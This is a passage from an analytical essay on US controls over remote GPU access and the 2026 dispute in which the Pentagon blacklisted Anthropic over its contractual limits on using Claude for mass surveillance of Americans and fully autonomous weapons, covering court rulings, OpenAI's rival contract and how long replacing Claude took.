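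The operator also has to be trustworthy, because monitoring customers does little good if the operator itself breaks the rules. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, is under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened controls on remote access to GPUs. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim was to bring protections for remote access closer to those for physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the main requirement is that an exporter get a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that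 provides more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 760 H200s, to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue the service.

This restriction is identity-based, so it should reduce substitution as well as diversion. But it also affects Chinese businesses that rent computing power for harmless work.

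The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that operate as one. Training a large model requires thousands of closely connected chips, so a company doing this will find the limit hard to avoid. Running a chatbot is easier to divide among unconnected data centres that each stay below the threshold, and each customer the company serves abroad frees some of its computing power at home.

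## Anthropic's limits on Pentagon use

In early 2026, the US government refused to accept Anthropic's limits on its military's use of Claude, although it insists that Chinese buyers keep Nvidia's chips out of military work. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for most purposes, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon spent about seven months replacing Claude.

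### The two refused uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She noted that the remaining limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

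In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive wrote that current models were too unreliable for such weapons. He also wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a profile of anyone. A promise to obey the law would therefore not prevent this kind of surveillance.

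Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic*). But he also said that no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused and called the threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months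 to phase them out. Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement the same day. The agreement allowed use for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it contained the same two red lines and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions. After criticism that the surveillance terms were weak, including Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, OpenAI announced additional language on 2 March. The table compares the revised terms with the limits Anthropic had refused to drop.

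| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's contract after 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data |
| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Supplier's control | None after delivery | OpenAI runs the safeguards, and its cleared staff are involved |

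The new language covered the purchased records that Amodei had described four days earlier. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. But the ban covers only deliberate surveillance, so it probably does not apply to Americans' messages that turn up in a search for foreign ones.

The weapons clause is weaker, since it mostly repeats rules that already bind the Pentagon. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stand today, so the Pentagon can't loosen the clause by changing its policy. OpenAI also argues that its models can't be used in autonomous weapons because the models run only in the cloud. That rules out drones that must work offline, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for connected weapons. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI offered the public no proof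 that its red lines would hold.

### Two designations and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in March. Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under the first law, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems, was illegal. She found that the government's real aim had been to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public. Anthropic had received its formal notice on 4 March. That same day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had called the company a security threat, wrote "I think we are very close here" to Amodei about a new contract.

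The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read the second law more broadly, as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law did not cover a contractor who openly enforces limits on use.

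On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to rehear it. The outcome matters to contractors who want to use Claude, but the Pentagon itself had already replaced Claude.

### What Claude's permitted work could have freed

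Claude's permitted work included intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. If Claude saved time or money on this work, the Pentagon could have assigned some analysts to watch Americans, or put more programmers' time or money into autonomous weapons, without breaching Anthropic's terms.

This is only a possibility. Lin's account of the facts doesn't show that the Pentagon moved staff or money to the refused uses, or how much time Claude saved. The Pentagon may not have known either. In February it was still asking its commands how much they used Claude, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*. The analysts may have done more analysis, as the office workers in the studies of saved time mostly did more of their own work.

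Even if the Pentagon had moved analysts to the surveillance that Amodei feared, they could have done little of it. If 1,000 analysts each compiled one profile every working day, they would produce about 250,000 profiles a year, covering less than 0.1% of Americans. A model could profile the whole population, so the limit would withhold nearly all of this ability unless the Pentagon had another model.

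Programmers freed from other work would be more useful for weapons, because they can write conventional targeting software without a language model. They could also reuse code that Claude had helped write for permitted work. Removing Claude from the Pentagon's computers does not remove the work it has already helped produce. Trade associations told Lin that some contractors' products had Anthropic-assisted work embedded in them.

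The limits may also have blocked nothing the Pentagon wanted to do. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. That fits Parnell's claim that the Pentagon wanted neither use, but the statement is weak evidence because Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude.

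### How long it took to replace Claude

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. If those vendors would allow the uses Anthropic refused, its limits could only delay those uses until another model was ready. But Hegseth was negotiating and had reason to make Anthropic feel replaceable. Three days later OpenAI, one of the obvious alternatives, announced that it had the same two red lines as Anthropic.

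The time needed to replace Claude is better evidence. In February it was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Defense One's sources thought the military might need three months, or possibly twelve or more, to regain such a powerful tool there. Staff would have to reconfigure the data they fed the models, work out how to share data with intelligence agencies that also used Claude, and test the replacements. Claude was the only such model there partly because it was the easiest to deploy on Amazon's cloud, which the Pentagon relies on heavily. A rival with an equally good model would still have had to get it installed on those networks.

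By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). Its 180-day deadline for removing Claude expired at the start of September. On 11 September officials expected to move the remaining classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

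The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to a Korean account, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The move was late because Claude was part of so many systems, including Maven, a platform that the software company Palantir runs to sort and analyse intelligence.

Claude was therefore replaceable, but not quickly. Anthropic could probably have delayed the uses it refused by less than seven months, because most of that time went on moving existing work. A new surveillance project would have had no Claude-based system to dismantle, so it could have started once a willing supplier's model was on the right network. The Pentagon also had little reason to finish the switch before its own deadline. But the date of the switch doesn't show that the new models do the work as well as Claude did.

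### Refusing to take part

A supplier may want a limit even if it expects the customer to get the same help elsewhere, because it does not want to take part itself, whether or not the limit changes what the customer can do. A doctor, for example, may refuse to assist at an execution without believing that the refusal will save the prisoner.

Amodei's behaviour fits refusal better than withholding. He said that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience", but offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He also offered to work on making autonomous weapons more reliable, which would be odd if he wanted to keep them from the military permanently. Fungibility is a weak objection to this kind of refusal, because an analyst's move to a new job does not make Claude a participant in the new work. Refusal also avoids lending the company's good name to the practice, which is related to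 the legitimacy argument in *Holder*.

Anthropic could refuse permission for some uses, but it couldn't see the Pentagon's requests, so it couldn't make sure that Claude wasn't used for them. The work it permitted was also close to the work it refused. Amodei supports partially autonomous weapons, and Claude could help plan an attack as long as a person made the final decision. Someone who thinks a company is responsible for the foreseeable results of its help will think this distinction excuses too much.

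### Keeping unreliable models out of lethal decisions

The case for the weapons limit also rests on Anthropic's claim that large language models were not ready for fully autonomous weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, agreed. If they are right, the limit prohibits a use that the military would be better off without.

Engineers freed by Claude might build an autonomous weapon with conventional software, but that would not defeat this purpose, because Claude would not control the weapon. Another supplier could defeat it by providing an equally unreliable model, in which case Anthropic's limit would have prevented Claude's mistakes without making anyone safer.

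The Pentagon can reply that it tests weapons before using them and judges military risk better than a software company. But its own lawyers argued at a hearing in July that AI models are too enormous and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). They meant this as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but it also weakens the Pentagon's reply and is a reason to listen to a developer that warns its model might fail. The argument for listening to the developer should become less persuasive as models improve, and Amodei accepts that fully autonomous weapons may one day be vital to national defence. The argument also gives much less support to the surveillance limit, which he defended mainly as a matter of rights.

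### Whether the refusal set a norm

One company's refusal could withhold much more if its competitors adopted the same limits, and there is some evidence that they were moving that way. Workers at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Amodei, and OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company. OpenAI's new clause on purchased data followed Amodei's complaint so closely that he may well have influenced it, though other critics were also pressing OpenAI.

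But the government also made an example of Anthropic. The company told Lin's court that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Trade associations said their members feared similar treatment, and Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. If the appeals court's ruling stands, suppliers may avoid setting limits. Lin's ruling gives them some protection when they publicly criticise the government, but she said the Pentagon is free to choose another vendor.

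### Who decides on lawful military use

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Unlike elected leaders, Amodei does not answer to voters for how the armed forces fight. Michael also feared that Claude might stop working during a mission. He claimed that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits only if the Pentagon called for permission in real time, and commanders should not have to depend on such a call.

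The objection is much weaker against a limit that both sides know about before they sign. Amodei denied wanting any role in operational decisions and said the exceptions concerned broad areas of use (*Where things stand with the Department of War*, 2026). The Pentagon could plan around those exceptions or buy another model. Lin found that Anthropic could not shut down a copy of Claude it had already delivered. The appeals court answered that the Pentagon would need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. But OpenAI says its contract leaves it in charge of safeguards it can update while the Pentagon is using the model. That seems to give OpenAI a more direct way to interrupt a mission than Anthropic had, so fear of interruption can't fully explain why the Pentagon accepted one supplier and blacklisted the other.

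Hegseth's complaint about a veto is also hard to reconcile with his claim to have many other vendors. A supplier has something like a veto only until the customer can replace it, which in Anthropic's case was a matter of months. During that time the Pentagon could fairly complain about depending on one company, but it could have reduced that dependence without blacklisting Anthropic.

Congress could settle the question with more authority than either Anthropic or the Pentagon. Defense One noted in February that the Pentagon had its own policy limits on autonomous weapons but that Congress had passed none. A law would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, and would cover work by analysts and engineers who had time for it because AI was handling their permitted tasks.
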